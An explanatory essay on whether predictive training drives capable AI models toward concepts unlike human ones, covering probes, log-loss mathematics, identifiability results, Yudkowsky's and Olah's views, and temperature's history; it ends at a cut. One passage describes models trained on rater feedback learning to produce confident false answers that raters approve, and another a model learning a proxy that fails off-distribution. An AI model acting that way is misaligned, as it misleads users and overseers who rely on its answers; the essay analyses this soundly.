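# Does reality push capable AI models towards concepts unlike ours?

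## What is a model's concept, and how does data shape it?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. As it learns, it begins to treat some things alike and others differently. It may draw the same distinctions as people (dogs from wolves, poisonous from edible) or different ones, and researchers disagree about which becomes more likely as models improve. A model that learns by predicting the world is corrected by what actually happens, whatever concepts people use. One hypothesis is that this correction moves more capable models towards increasingly alien concepts. A rival hypothesis is that it moves all good learners, including people, towards the same concepts. Both are claims about how far data determines a learner's concepts, which depends on what a concept is inside a machine and how learning to predict can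 change it.

### Representations, concepts and probes

Most present-day models are neural networks. A network turns its input, such as a photograph or text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, combines them and produces a new list. The network uses the last list to compute a probability for each possible outcome. For a language model, the outcomes are tokens, the words and pieces of words that might come next in a text. In training by prediction, a program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next and calculates a penalty, called the loss. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody specifies which features of the text the network should pick out, and the only ground truth its predictions are checked against is the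 next token.

The lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output are its representation of that input. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where inputs that the network handles similarly tend to lie close together. A concept is a distinction or variable that the system encodes and uses across many cases, so it is more general than the encoding of one photograph. For example, a direction in the space along which pictures of dogs lie further out than other pictures would be a candidate, if later layers use it. The part of a system that predicts how its surroundings behave is its world model.

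To find out whether a network encodes a concept, researchers fit a probe, a simple classifier or regression that tries to read the concept off the network's internal numbers. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this in a setting where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) only on strings of the letters A, B and C, generated by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer, who knew the rules of the process but could not see its state, would assign probabilities to the three states after each letter. Plotted in a triangle, the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from 64 of the network's internal numbers to the ideal observer's probabilities, and the regression's predictions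 reproduced the fractal. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression was not producing the fractal by itself.

A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) notes that engineers call any useful internal encoding a representation, while philosophers ask what makes a state stand for one thing and not another. The paper borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. The state correlates with dogs, but it correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light",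 so correlation alone cannot settle which of the two it represents. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends partly on what the rest of the system does with the state. This is why use belongs in the definition of a concept. To show use, a researcher has to alter the internal numbers and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Probes also require the researcher to already have a concept to look for, which is a serious limit when the concepts may be alien. Another method avoids this by comparing which items two systems treat as similar. It works even if two networks have representations of different lengths whose individual numbers don't correspond, or if one system is a person, whose representations we can't read as a list of numbers. If a person and a network both put a husky closer to a wolf than to a sheep, they agree about those three animals, and the same comparison works for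 thousands of items. The degree of agreement is called the representational alignment of the two systems, and there are many formulas for it. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared the relations among objects rather than the objects' individual encodings. The paper also notes that agreement about similarity doesn't establish whether the two systems hold the same information about the world.

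### How prediction creates distinctions

The way the loss works explains why a network draws one distinction and ignores another. Language models and most classifiers train on log loss. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines this as the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was a half, and 3.32 bits if it was a tenth. A forecaster minimizes the average loss by giving the true probabilities. The average loss is then the entropy of the outcome, written H, which measures how uncertain the outcome remains.

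Now let S be the state of the world, Y the outcome, and M what a model retains of S after it has merged some states together. A model that keeps every state apart can bring its average loss down to H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows the state. A model with only M can get no lower than H(Y|M). The merger therefore costs

H(Y|M) − H(Y|S) = I(Y; S|M),

where the right-hand side is the conditional mutual information: what the state still has to tell about the outcome once M is known. So the extra loss is exactly the information about the outcome that the merger throws away. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the merged states lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Predictive pressure is this quantity seen from the other side, the reduction in loss that a learner gains by drawing the distinction. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three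 or more possible outcomes, any loss function that meets a mild consistency condition measures the benefit of extra information in the same way, up to scale. With only two outcomes, other measures are also admissible.

Suppose two kinds of mushroom are equally common, and one is poisonous with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. A model that lumps them together can do no better than predict a 0.5 chance of poison each time, which gives a loss of 1 bit per prediction. A model that distinguishes them can predict 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Its loss is 0.152 bits when the more likely outcome occurs, which is nine times in ten, and 3.322 bits otherwise. The average is 0.469 bits, so the distinction reduces the loss by 0.531 bits per prediction. This reduction doesn't depend on what people call the mushrooms. It is the same if the local language has one word for both, and if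 the language has two words for mushrooms that are equally poisonous, predicting poison gives the model no reason to separate them. A language model is different because it also has to predict the words themselves. Smaller differences between the mushrooms matter much less. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the distinction would reduce the loss by only 0.007 bits.

A model can also keep distinctions that matter only for predicting later observations. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process in which many histories call for the same forecast of the next token but different forecasts of later ones. A model that merged those histories would predict the next token just as well but later tokens worse. Their transformer kept the histories apart. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect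 fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). The distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined the internal states from all layers, since the last layer can drop whatever is not needed to predict the next token. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that next-token training does not guarantee such distinctions in general, because for some data a model can predict the next token even though its final layer lacks the information needed to forecast the whole future.

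How much a distinction matters to training also depends on how often it comes up. If the two mushrooms figure in one prediction out of a million, separating them lowers the average loss by about half a millionth of a bit. The weaker distinction between 0.6 and 0.5, if it bears on one prediction in a hundred, lowers it by over a hundred times as much. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of learning on this product of frequency and gain. They suppose that a network learns discrete units of skill or knowledge. A unit that helps in a fraction p of cases, and lowers the loss there from b to a, lowers the average loss by p(b − a). An ideally trained network learns the units with the largest reductions first. If each unit takes up C weights, a network with N weights can hold only about N/C of them. The amount of data also limits what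 the network learns, because a unit that needs some minimum number of examples can't be learned until the training set is large enough to contain them.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some common and some very rare. Each subtask had its own hidden selection of three bits, and the network had to report whether an odd number of them were 1. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least common. In language models of increasing size, however, predictions of most individual tokens improved at several sizes rather than at just one, which suggests that predicting a single token usually draws on many units.

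Frequency also affects how quickly a model learns a task. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the learning signal for a task under plain gradient descent is proportional to how often the task occurs, so a task ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn; other training procedures break this relation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) also takes difficulty into account. In its derivation, a computation's priority is the share of examples that need it divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. For instance, learning to square a number first and applying that three times may be far easier than learning to compute the eighth power directly. In an experiment with 64 equally difficult tasks of different frequency, the network tended to learn the common ones first (the rank correlation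 between frequency and time of learning was −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect ordering). Each task went from unsolved to solved rather suddenly, while the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

A model tends to learn a rare distinction late, and only if it has enough capacity, data and training time, unless what it has already learned makes the distinction easy. If human concepts cover mainly the common and useful distinctions, the ones people lack would be disproportionately among those that models learn last. That premise is a conjecture about people, and the mathematics doesn't bear on it.

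### What prediction leaves open

Predictive pressure determines which states a good model must distinguish, but not how the model represents the difference. Suppose a prediction depends only on a ball's mass and speed. One network represents a ball by its mass, 2, and speed, 3. Another represents the same ball by its momentum, 6 (mass times speed), and kinetic energy, 9 (half the mass times the speed squared). We can recover the first pair from the second, since speed is twice the energy divided by the momentum (18/6 = 3) and mass is the momentum squared divided by twice the energy (36/18 = 2). The conversion is invertible for moving balls, so both networks distinguish exactly the same cases, and log loss cannot favour either.

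But the two networks differ in which balls they represent as similar. In terms of mass and speed, the first ball is at a distance of 1 from a ball of mass 3 and speed 3, and 0.9 from a ball of mass 2 and speed 3.9, so the faster ball is closer. In terms of momentum and energy, those distances are 5.4 and 6.5, so the heavier ball is closer. Two systems can therefore make identical predictions from identical information and still differ in which things they represent as similar.

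Computation helps determine which coding a model learns when the loss does not. Shannon's theory of information, on which the argument about mergers rests, assumes observers with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) stresses this assumption and proposes a measure for learners whose computing power is limited. A recoding changes nothing for an unlimited observer, but a real network has only a fixed number of layers to compute with. It needs less computation to predict how far the ball will compress a spring if its coding already contains the energy, and less to predict the reading on a weighing scale if its coding contains the mass. The form of the coding therefore depends on both the architecture and the mix of tasks.

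A bias towards simple forms also shapes a model's concepts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five small hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so the data did not explicitly mark the processes as separate. A network could track every combination of hidden states jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10. Their transformers ended up using about 11, even when they had ample room for the joint form.

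The more telling experiment replaced some of the tokens with random noise. The noise makes the observer's beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so the compact form now loses information and predicts less accurately. The transformers still learned the compact form within a few hundred training steps, and used more dimensions only later, as training continued to reduce the loss. When there was little noise, they kept the compact form throughout training. These were small networks trained on synthetic data, and the effect was less clear in other network designs. Still, the result means that a model can go for a while without learning a distinction that would improve its predictions, because a simpler scheme predicts nearly as well.

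The route that training takes can also matter, because networks with identical output can have different concepts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that output the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed target picture. The others learned to copy that picture by gradient descent. The networks were small enough to display what every internal unit does as an image. The evolved network had built the skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the copies had split and tangled the same regularities. These networks each produce a single picture, so they are very different from language models, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

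### When data does fix the form

The freedom shrinks a great deal under some conditions. Mathematicians call a representation identifiable when the data determines it up to some known, harmless transformation, and the best-known result of this kind covers ordinary language models and classifiers. The last layer of such a model turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and each possible outcome y has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two models of this form give exactly the same probabilities, then f(x) = A f′(x), where f′ is the second model's representation and A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

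The proof compares the probabilities of two outcomes, y₁ and y₀. The logarithm of their ratio is f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). Since the two models assign the same probabilities, this number is the same for both, so each pair of outcomes gives an equation relating f(x) to f′(x). With M pairs whose differences point in independent directions, these equations can be solved to give f(x) as a matrix times f′(x). The diversity condition requires that enough such pairs exist. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the length of its representation.

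The theorem rules out the case of the two balls in the last layer, but it doesn't constrain earlier layers. No matrix turns mass and speed into momentum and energy, so if two such models make the same predictions, one cannot encode mass and speed in its last layer while the other encodes momentum and energy. Anything a linear probe can read from one model's last layer, a linear probe can also read from the other's. However, the matrix may stretch some directions and shrink others, so an item's nearest neighbours can still differ between the models.

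The theorem also requires exactly equal predictions, and real models only come close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. They construct pairs of models whose predictions differ by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose representations no matrix can even approximately match. Roughly, both models gather their inputs into a cluster for each outcome, but arrange the clusters differently. The arrangement affects the tiny probabilities that the models give to wrong answers, but these add almost nothing to the difference between their predictions once both are nearly certain of the right answer. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between image classifiers that performed about equally well. On synthetic data, however, they found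 that wider networks learned more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues had likewise found that representations came closer to a linear match as data, network size and training increased. Large models therefore seem to tend towards the match that the theorem describes, but it isn't guaranteed for any given pair.

Whether a model matches the hidden variables that produced its data is a separate question from whether two models match each other. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, answer it for one kind of predictive learner. The learner is trained on pairs of related views, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and must give both views similar codes while keeping its codes spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. If the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, the best possible code is a rotation or reflection of them, because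 any nonlinear distortion would be less predictable. For example, if a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, a purely quadratic distortion of it has a correlation of only 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, only Gaussian variables carry this guarantee. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) has a related condition for systems that act as well as observe: the true directions must be more predictable than any nonlinear alternative.

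A rotation preserves all distances, so it doesn't change similarity comparisons. But each number in a rotated representation may still mix several variables, such as position and colour. *DSReg* (2026) presents a method for recovering each variable separately, up to order and sign, because a representation can contain the full state while mixing all the physical factors together. These proofs assume a list of true variables, and it is disputed whether the world has one.

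### Three ways of being alien

People may mean different things when they call a model's concept alien. The simplest is a concept that people lack. For example, foragers might use one name for two kinds of mushroom that a model separates because doing so improves its predictions by half a bit. People could still learn the distinction and name it, and foragers would benefit.

A model's concept may instead overlap only partly with a human one. For example, a model might group the poisonous mushroom with a certain berry because both contain the same toxin, and put the harmless mushroom in another group. Its category would then include part of "mushroom" and part of "berry" but match neither. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes machine concepts that partly overlap with ours in this way, and recommends new words for them. It also cautions that a word lets people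 refer to a concept without yet understanding it, and that new words work best for ideas just beyond what people already grasp.

The strongest claim is that a concept cannot be explained in human terms at any length. A precedent in psychology is the suggestion that children's concepts change so much as they grow that there may be no common terms for comparing them with an adult's. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention this alongside Locke's question of whether two people see the same colours.

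Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. If a network and a group of people disagree about which items are similar, the network may have categories that cut across human ones. But the network that uses momentum and energy would also disagree with people who think in mass and speed, even though it lacks nothing that they have and two lines of algebra translate everything. A linear probe for mass would also fail on that network, because mass there is momentum squared divided by twice the energy, which no linear formula yields. That failure reflects how the network encodes mass and is not evidence that its concepts cannot be translated into ours. A successful probe is no safer as evidence of likeness, since it finds the concept that the researcher was looking for and misses any that nobody thought to look for.

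If scientists learn a distinction from a model that nobody had drawn before, and go on to use it, that is good evidence that people lacked the concept. It is also evidence against the concept being untranslatable. Evidence for an untranslatable concept would be much harder to find, because it would require people who still can't predict how the model will apply the concept to new cases after good teaching and plenty of examples. Even then, they might have failed because of how they were taught.

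## Why might a better world model bring less human concepts?

The divergence argument starts from predictive pressure and ends with alien concepts. It has four steps:

1. Training by prediction rewards distinctions that make predictions more accurate.
2. Human concepts fit human senses, memory and needs.
3. A learner with other senses, more memory or other tasks can find concepts that predict better.
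4. So as learners become more capable, their concepts move away from ours.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website about existential risk, argues that a model's concepts should diverge further from ours as it gets better at modelling the world, if the world's real structure (the "ground truth") is very unlike the one our concepts describe and strongly shapes what the model learns. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The essay adds that the argument might hold even if the idea of a ground truth makes no sense, because some concepts could still be more useful than ours.

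It also gives another reason to expect alien concepts, which is that there may be many ways of dividing up reality and ours may be just one of them. This doesn't support the fourth step, though. If the alternatives all predict equally well, a weak model is as likely to learn a strange one as a strong model is, and further training won't push either to change.

### How good are the steps?

Log loss rewards useful distinctions, as with the two mushrooms, but a language model also has to predict people's words. Log loss therefore also rewards it for learning human concepts, at least as facts about people. For example, botany has no category of weeds, since a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want where it is, but knowing the category helps a model predict much better what gardeners write.

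Some human concepts, such as those for colours, clearly reflect human limits. Our eyes have three types of colour receptor, so two lights with quite different mixtures of wavelengths look identical to us if they excite the three types equally. An instrument that measures thirty bands of wavelength can distinguish them. Other human concepts seem to depend much less on us. Trees share wood, roots, leaves and a way of growing, so anyone who knows that something is a tree can predict a lot about it, whatever their eyes are like. But such examples are a biased sample, because any equally useful groupings that people can't conceive of wouldn't be on a list of human concepts. The example of trees is evidence that some of our concepts follow the structure of the world, but it doesn't show how much of that structure we've missed.

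People probably haven't found all the concepts worth having, since they have lacked useful ones before. For most of history, nobody had the concept of entropy, though it would have been useful to anyone who wanted to build an engine.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "can find better concepts" to "moves away from ours", because a learner can add a concept without giving up an old one. A birdwatcher who learns to tell twenty species of gull apart still knows what a gull is. A concept would disappear only if the drawbacks of keeping it outweighed the benefits, and larger networks have more room to keep everything. A more capable model could therefore learn more concepts that people lack and still keep every human one, even as human concepts became a smaller share of the total.

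*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that a more advanced system probably won't find a better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. It considers alien concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. It also predicts that an AI will invent concepts for its own activities, much as people invented "pawn" for chess.

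### Yudkowsky's two claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes two claims about AI's knowledge of the world that seem hard to combine. Both are in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The first is that questions about what the environment is like have "a single bucket of answers", and that training pushes a learner into it. When a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A faulty way of forming beliefs also makes predictions worse, so gradient descent corrects that too. Yudkowsky says reality doesn't correct goals in the same way. The second claim is that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He thought it very likely that the contents of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would not translate well into human thinking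 even if we could read them.

Reality corrects people as well as AI models. Someone who mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one falls ill, and their neighbours learn from it too. If correction pushes every learner towards the same answers, people should also be moving towards them, and one might expect human and AI concepts to converge.

The claims can be consistent in two ways. First, learners can agree on every answer and still encode the world differently, as with the network that used momentum and energy in place of mass and speed. Second, people have learned from reality only about things they had occasion to predict, so a machine may know many answers that we have never reached. But both lead to a milder alienness than Yudkowsky describes, because algebra translates between the two encodings of the ball, and people can learn new distinctions. Neither gives a reason to expect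 concepts that can't be put in human terms, and the essay cites no experiment on GPT-3 that would.

Another item on MIRI's list gives a better reason to think that correction could lead to alien concepts. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and the raters make systematic errors. The rating serves as the ground truth, so the model that predicts it best also predicts the errors. Suppose raters tend to mark confident answers as correct. The most predictive concept is then "answer that a rater would mark as correct", which includes some confident false answers and excludes some hesitant true ones. The developers hoped the model would learn the concept "true answer". The model's concept differs from the intended one because it is more accurate about people, but it can still be described in one line of plain English.

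Yudkowsky has since put his view more modestly. He has said that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and that he expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the learner's own make-up. One of his examples is "easy to understand". How easy a proof is depends on who is reading it, so an AI without anything like human effort might have no such category and might instead sort problems by the methods that solve them. This seems right for a model sorting its own problems, but a model that has to predict which exam questions students will fail needs to know what students find easy.

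### A model that computes with quantum fields

A thought experiment from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, takes this disagreement to an extreme. In it, a model represents the world directly as quantum fields, the basic objects of modern particle physics, and makes predictions by computing how the fields change. To predict what a woman will say next, it computes the behaviour of all the matter in her body and the air around her. No variable in this computation stands for what she believes or intends. Those who fear divergence say training would never add one, because everything the model has to predict is a physical event, and it already predicts physical events as well as anything could.

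The formula for predictive pressure supports them. Let S be the full physical state and B the woman's beliefs. If her physical state settles what she believes, then

I(Y; B|S) = 0,

where Y is again the outcome. Once a model has all of S, distinguishing one belief from another can't reduce its loss any further.

One objection is that the model still has to predict people. If it is trained on text, it has to get from fields to words, and it practises this on every example. A physicist who knows relativity can still answer a school question in Newtonian terms, so a model this powerful could presumably use our concepts whenever they were useful. The reply is that it could, but that it doesn't need them to predict a person's words, because it only has to compute the sound waves that leave the woman's mouth to know what she will say.

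Even when two models predict equally well, the concepts they use may matter once there is no longer an outcome to check. Suppose developers train a model to predict a philosopher's verdicts on moral dilemmas, then use it on dilemmas he never sees. A model with a concept of his moral views could apply it to the new cases. But the quantum-field model might instead have learned to predict the sound waves in one corner of his study, or the contents of the computer memory that holds his essays. While he is in the study and his essays are in the memory, all of these give the same verdicts. Once he leaves and someone wipes the computer, the sound waves and memory contents no longer match his views, and there is no new verdict with which to correct the model. Testing it beforehand on examples held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem if they came from the same study and the same computer.

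The worry about new cases doesn't depend on quantum fields, since a more ordinary model could also learn a stand-in for the philosopher's views. The quantum fields add the claim that nothing favours concepts like "belief", which depends on the model having the whole physical state. A model with less information can predict better by tracking beliefs. Suppose the woman leaves her keys in one of two drawers, and half the time someone moves them to the other drawer while she is out. When she returns, she opens the drawer where she thinks they are 95% of the time. A model that tracks only where the keys are can do no better than guess which drawer she'll open, for an average loss of 1 bit. Also tracking where she thinks they are reduces the average loss to 0.29 bits.

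That model could do equally well here by recording where she last saw the keys, which isn't yet a concept of belief. But in other cases she might have learned of the move from a note or a phone call, or heard the drawer close. A single variable that combines all these sources and predicts what she does is simpler than a separate rule for each, and it serves many of the same purposes as our concept of belief. Its boundaries could still differ from those of our concept. For instance, it might leave out beliefs that never affect what anybody says or does.

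### The cost of computing everything

Any real predictor has to use summaries, because it can't store the whole physical state. An apple has around 10²⁵ atoms, and specifying its exact state would take at least one quantity per atom. Storing even a single bit about each atom would take over a trillion terabytes. Quantum physics greatly increases the storage needed, because the state of many particles together generally can't be split into a separate state for each. A full description of just 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A predictor that is part of the world would also have to store its own state along with everything else.

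This rules out the quantum-field model as a forecast of any real system, but the divergence argument still stands, because a model's summaries don't have to be ours. People can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, so we call an apple red, ripe and slightly bruised. A model with room for a million numbers per apple could record the firmness and sugar content of every small region of the flesh. That would still be an enormous compression of 10²⁵ quantities, but people don't think about apples that way. To conclude that the model needs human summaries, we would also have to show that some summaries are so much better than others that very different learners all find them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim of this kind.

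*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* acknowledges that the need for computation can limit how far a system's concepts diverge from ours. Developing new concepts takes resources, and using them may take more computation than using the old ones, as when someone calculates the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics instead of classical mechanics. Sometimes new concepts reduce the computation needed, since advanced mathematics can turn a hard problem into an instance of one already solved. According to the essay, these computational demands will matter less as systems become more advanced.

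More computing power will make calculations with a more fundamental theory easier, but a system might still have no use for them. For example, a 5-kilogram cannonball moving at 100 metres per second has a quantum wavelength of about 10⁻³⁶ metres, so the quantum correction to its path is far too small for any instrument to detect. The errors in a simple forecast of its path come mainly from air resistance and wind. A model with spare computing power would reduce its loss much more by modelling those, and people already have concepts of both. More computing power leads a learner away from human concepts only where the most useful remaining distinctions are ones that people don't draw.

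### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who works on interpretability (the study of what neural networks compute internally), once sketched a curve of how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of his thinking, explains the curve. The simplest models are easy to understand; a linear regression, for example, has one readable coefficient for each input. Olah's theory is that somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp and the models become easier to understand again. Olah supposed that this would continue until about human level, and that stronger models would then use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

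The vertical axis of this graph shows how well people understand a model, which depends on the people as well as the model. The account's author suggests that the curve may fall at the end only because the human reader is unaided, and that it might keep rising or level off if the overseer's abilities were amplified. If so, the alien concepts at the end of the curve are ones that people lack or find hard, but that could still be translated.

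Olah later warned people not to take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on informal observations of image classifiers. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no layers between input and output, but very hard if it has one. Large networks for small images are perhaps a little easier than that. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier from 2012, is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1, from 2014, is easier still.

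Olah also listed other explanations for the pattern. Weak networks may overfit, memorising peculiarities of their training examples, and the networks for photographs may look clearer only because their larger and harder dataset makes overfitting more difficult. Alternatively, the better photograph classifiers may have less superposition, which occurs when a network has more features to encode than it has units. The network then spreads each feature over several units, so a single unit responds to several unrelated things. These causes may also interact, or the pattern may be a quirk of vision models. Olah suspected a mixture, and thought that superposition was the main factor in language models.

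If superposition causes the dip in the curve, the dip reflects how networks store concepts and has little to do with which concepts they have. The final decline has even less support. No network on Olah's list has better general vision than people, so none could have shown what happens beyond human level. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the same curve to illustrate how an AI's concepts would change, and that part of its case is no stronger than the intuition behind the graph.

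Another objection is that the curve shows only one path, with human concepts at a fixed point along it, when there are vastly many possible concepts. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million kinds of thing, and there are about 2 to the power of a million ways to group some of those kinds into a category. A model could improve steadily without ever developing concepts close to ours, and could model the world about as well as we do while sorting things into quite different categories. On this view, a model could have alien concepts without having superhuman ability.

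Nearly all possible categories are useless for prediction. A category made up of half the birds and a third of the furniture predicts almost nothing. Prediction therefore rules out most categories, and "bird" may be one of the few good options among those similar to it. But prediction constrains the edges of a category less. A concept of "bird" that excluded ostriches and included the platypus would cause mistakes about both, but if both were rare in the data, the mistakes would add very little to the average loss, and a model could still predict well. Comparing a weak model's mistakes with those of small children might help show whether there is one path from worse concepts to better ones, or several. If there is one, the mistakes should be alike. If the model does about as well as the children but makes different mistakes, it is probably on a different path.

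### What happened to temperature

Physicists have improved their predictions about heat several times, and these improvements offer a test of whether better theories displace old concepts. People began with warmth and cold as human skin feels them. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Thermometers let people measure temperature separately from that feeling. In the late eighteenth century, chemists explained heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. In the nineteenth, physicists worked out that heat is a transfer of energy and that the temperature of an ordinary gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules as they fly about.

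Physicists dropped caloric altogether. They kept temperature, even though they now had a deeper description in terms of molecules, because it makes practical some calculations that would be far too long using molecules alone. To work out the pressure of a gas in a tank from its molecules, they would have to follow perhaps 10²⁵ of them. For a dilute gas, they can calculate the pressure almost exactly from the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature. These summaries depend little on human senses, so a machine that had to predict the pressure would have good reason to use them too.

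Statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of heat from the behaviour of many particles, did change what temperature means. It defines temperature by

1/T = dS/dE,

where S is now the entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we observe, and dS/dE is how fast the entropy grows as the system gains energy. For an ordinary gas this agrees with the old concept. For some other systems it gives results that would have made no sense to the makers of thermometers. Take ten particles that can each be in a low-energy or a high-energy state. With five in the high state there are 252 possible arrangements, and with six there are only 210, so adding energy has reduced the entropy and the temperature is negative. In 1951 the physicists Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature of this kind in the atomic nuclei of a crystal.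 Such a system is hotter than anything with a positive temperature, in the sense that heat flows out of it when the two touch.

With the better theory, people dropped one concept, kept another as a summary with altered boundaries, and added a new one, entropy. They also kept the feeling of warmth, which is still the right concept for predicting whether someone will let go of a railing. This is more complicated than a steady move away from human concepts, and it fits the idea that an old concept lasts as long as it still predicts something with little effort.

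MIRI's list has an example from the same part of physics. Yudkowsky remarks that people in the thirteenth century, even with a correct design for an air conditioner, wouldn't understand why cold air came out, because the machine uses physical laws they didn't know. Students now learn those laws at school, so people were able to acquire the concepts they lacked. But physics could include only concepts that scientists managed to explain to one another, and training puts no such restriction on a network. The history of temperature may therefore understate how far a model's concepts could move from ours.

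## Is there a ground truth for the universe?

People who say that training pushes a model towards the ground truth may mean the correct label for an example, the probability distribution that generates the data, the complete state of the world, or a privileged set of concepts for describing it. Only labels and the distribution enter a loss function. But the idea that better models will discover the privileged concepts and stop using ours assumes that such concepts exist, which philosophers have debated since Plato.

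### Labels and data distributions

A label is whatever the training program compares a prediction with. For a language model, it is the next token in the text, which is not in doubt. Labels that people supply are less straightforward. Suppose a hundred people look at a photograph of a fungus, and seventy call it a mushroom and thirty a toadstool. A model trained on the individual answers scores best by giving "mushroom" a probability of 0.7, while a model trained on the majority's answer scores best by giving it 1. Nothing about the fungus determines which label to use, so the developers have to choose, and gradient descent pushes the model towards whichever label they pick. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who study data annotation, argued in 2015 that it is a myth that every example has one correct label, because disagreement among annotators often means that the example is ambiguous.

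The data distribution gives the probability of each possible example. If outcomes follow a distribution P and a model predicts with a distribution Q, its average log loss is

H(P) + D(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the entropy of the outcomes and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. For the mushroom that is poisonous with probability 0.9, the lowest possible loss was 0.469 bits. A model that predicts 0.8 has an average loss of 0.522 bits, so its error costs it 0.053 bits per prediction. The model never sees P itself, which affects training only through the examples.

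When Shai and colleagues trained transformers on strings of letters, they specified the process P that generated the strings. Nobody specified such a process for the text on the internet, which comes from billions of people whose language keeps changing. The statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that probabilities exist in the world and took them to be degrees of belief. Developers don't need P to exist, because they can train a model on part of a large collection of text and test it on text they held back.

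### The complete state of the world

In classical physics, the complete state of the world is the position and velocity of every particle and the state of any fields. That idea is coherent, even though nobody could write the state down. Quantum physics makes it more contentious. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued in 1935 that the quantum description of a system leaves something out. Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996 that a system has properties only relative to other systems it interacts with, in which case no single list of facts covers everything. Other physicists think that one quantum state for the whole universe is the complete description.

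Whoever is right, the state can affect training only through the data it causes. The formula for predictive pressure included a full state S to calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, but training never computes that loss. If two different states of the world produced exactly the same data, the same training run would produce the same model in both.

Even a complete description of the universe's state wouldn't determine which concepts a learner should use. A list of the positions of 10²⁵ atoms doesn't specify where an apple ends, or that it belongs with other apples rather than with the bowl.

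### Natural properties

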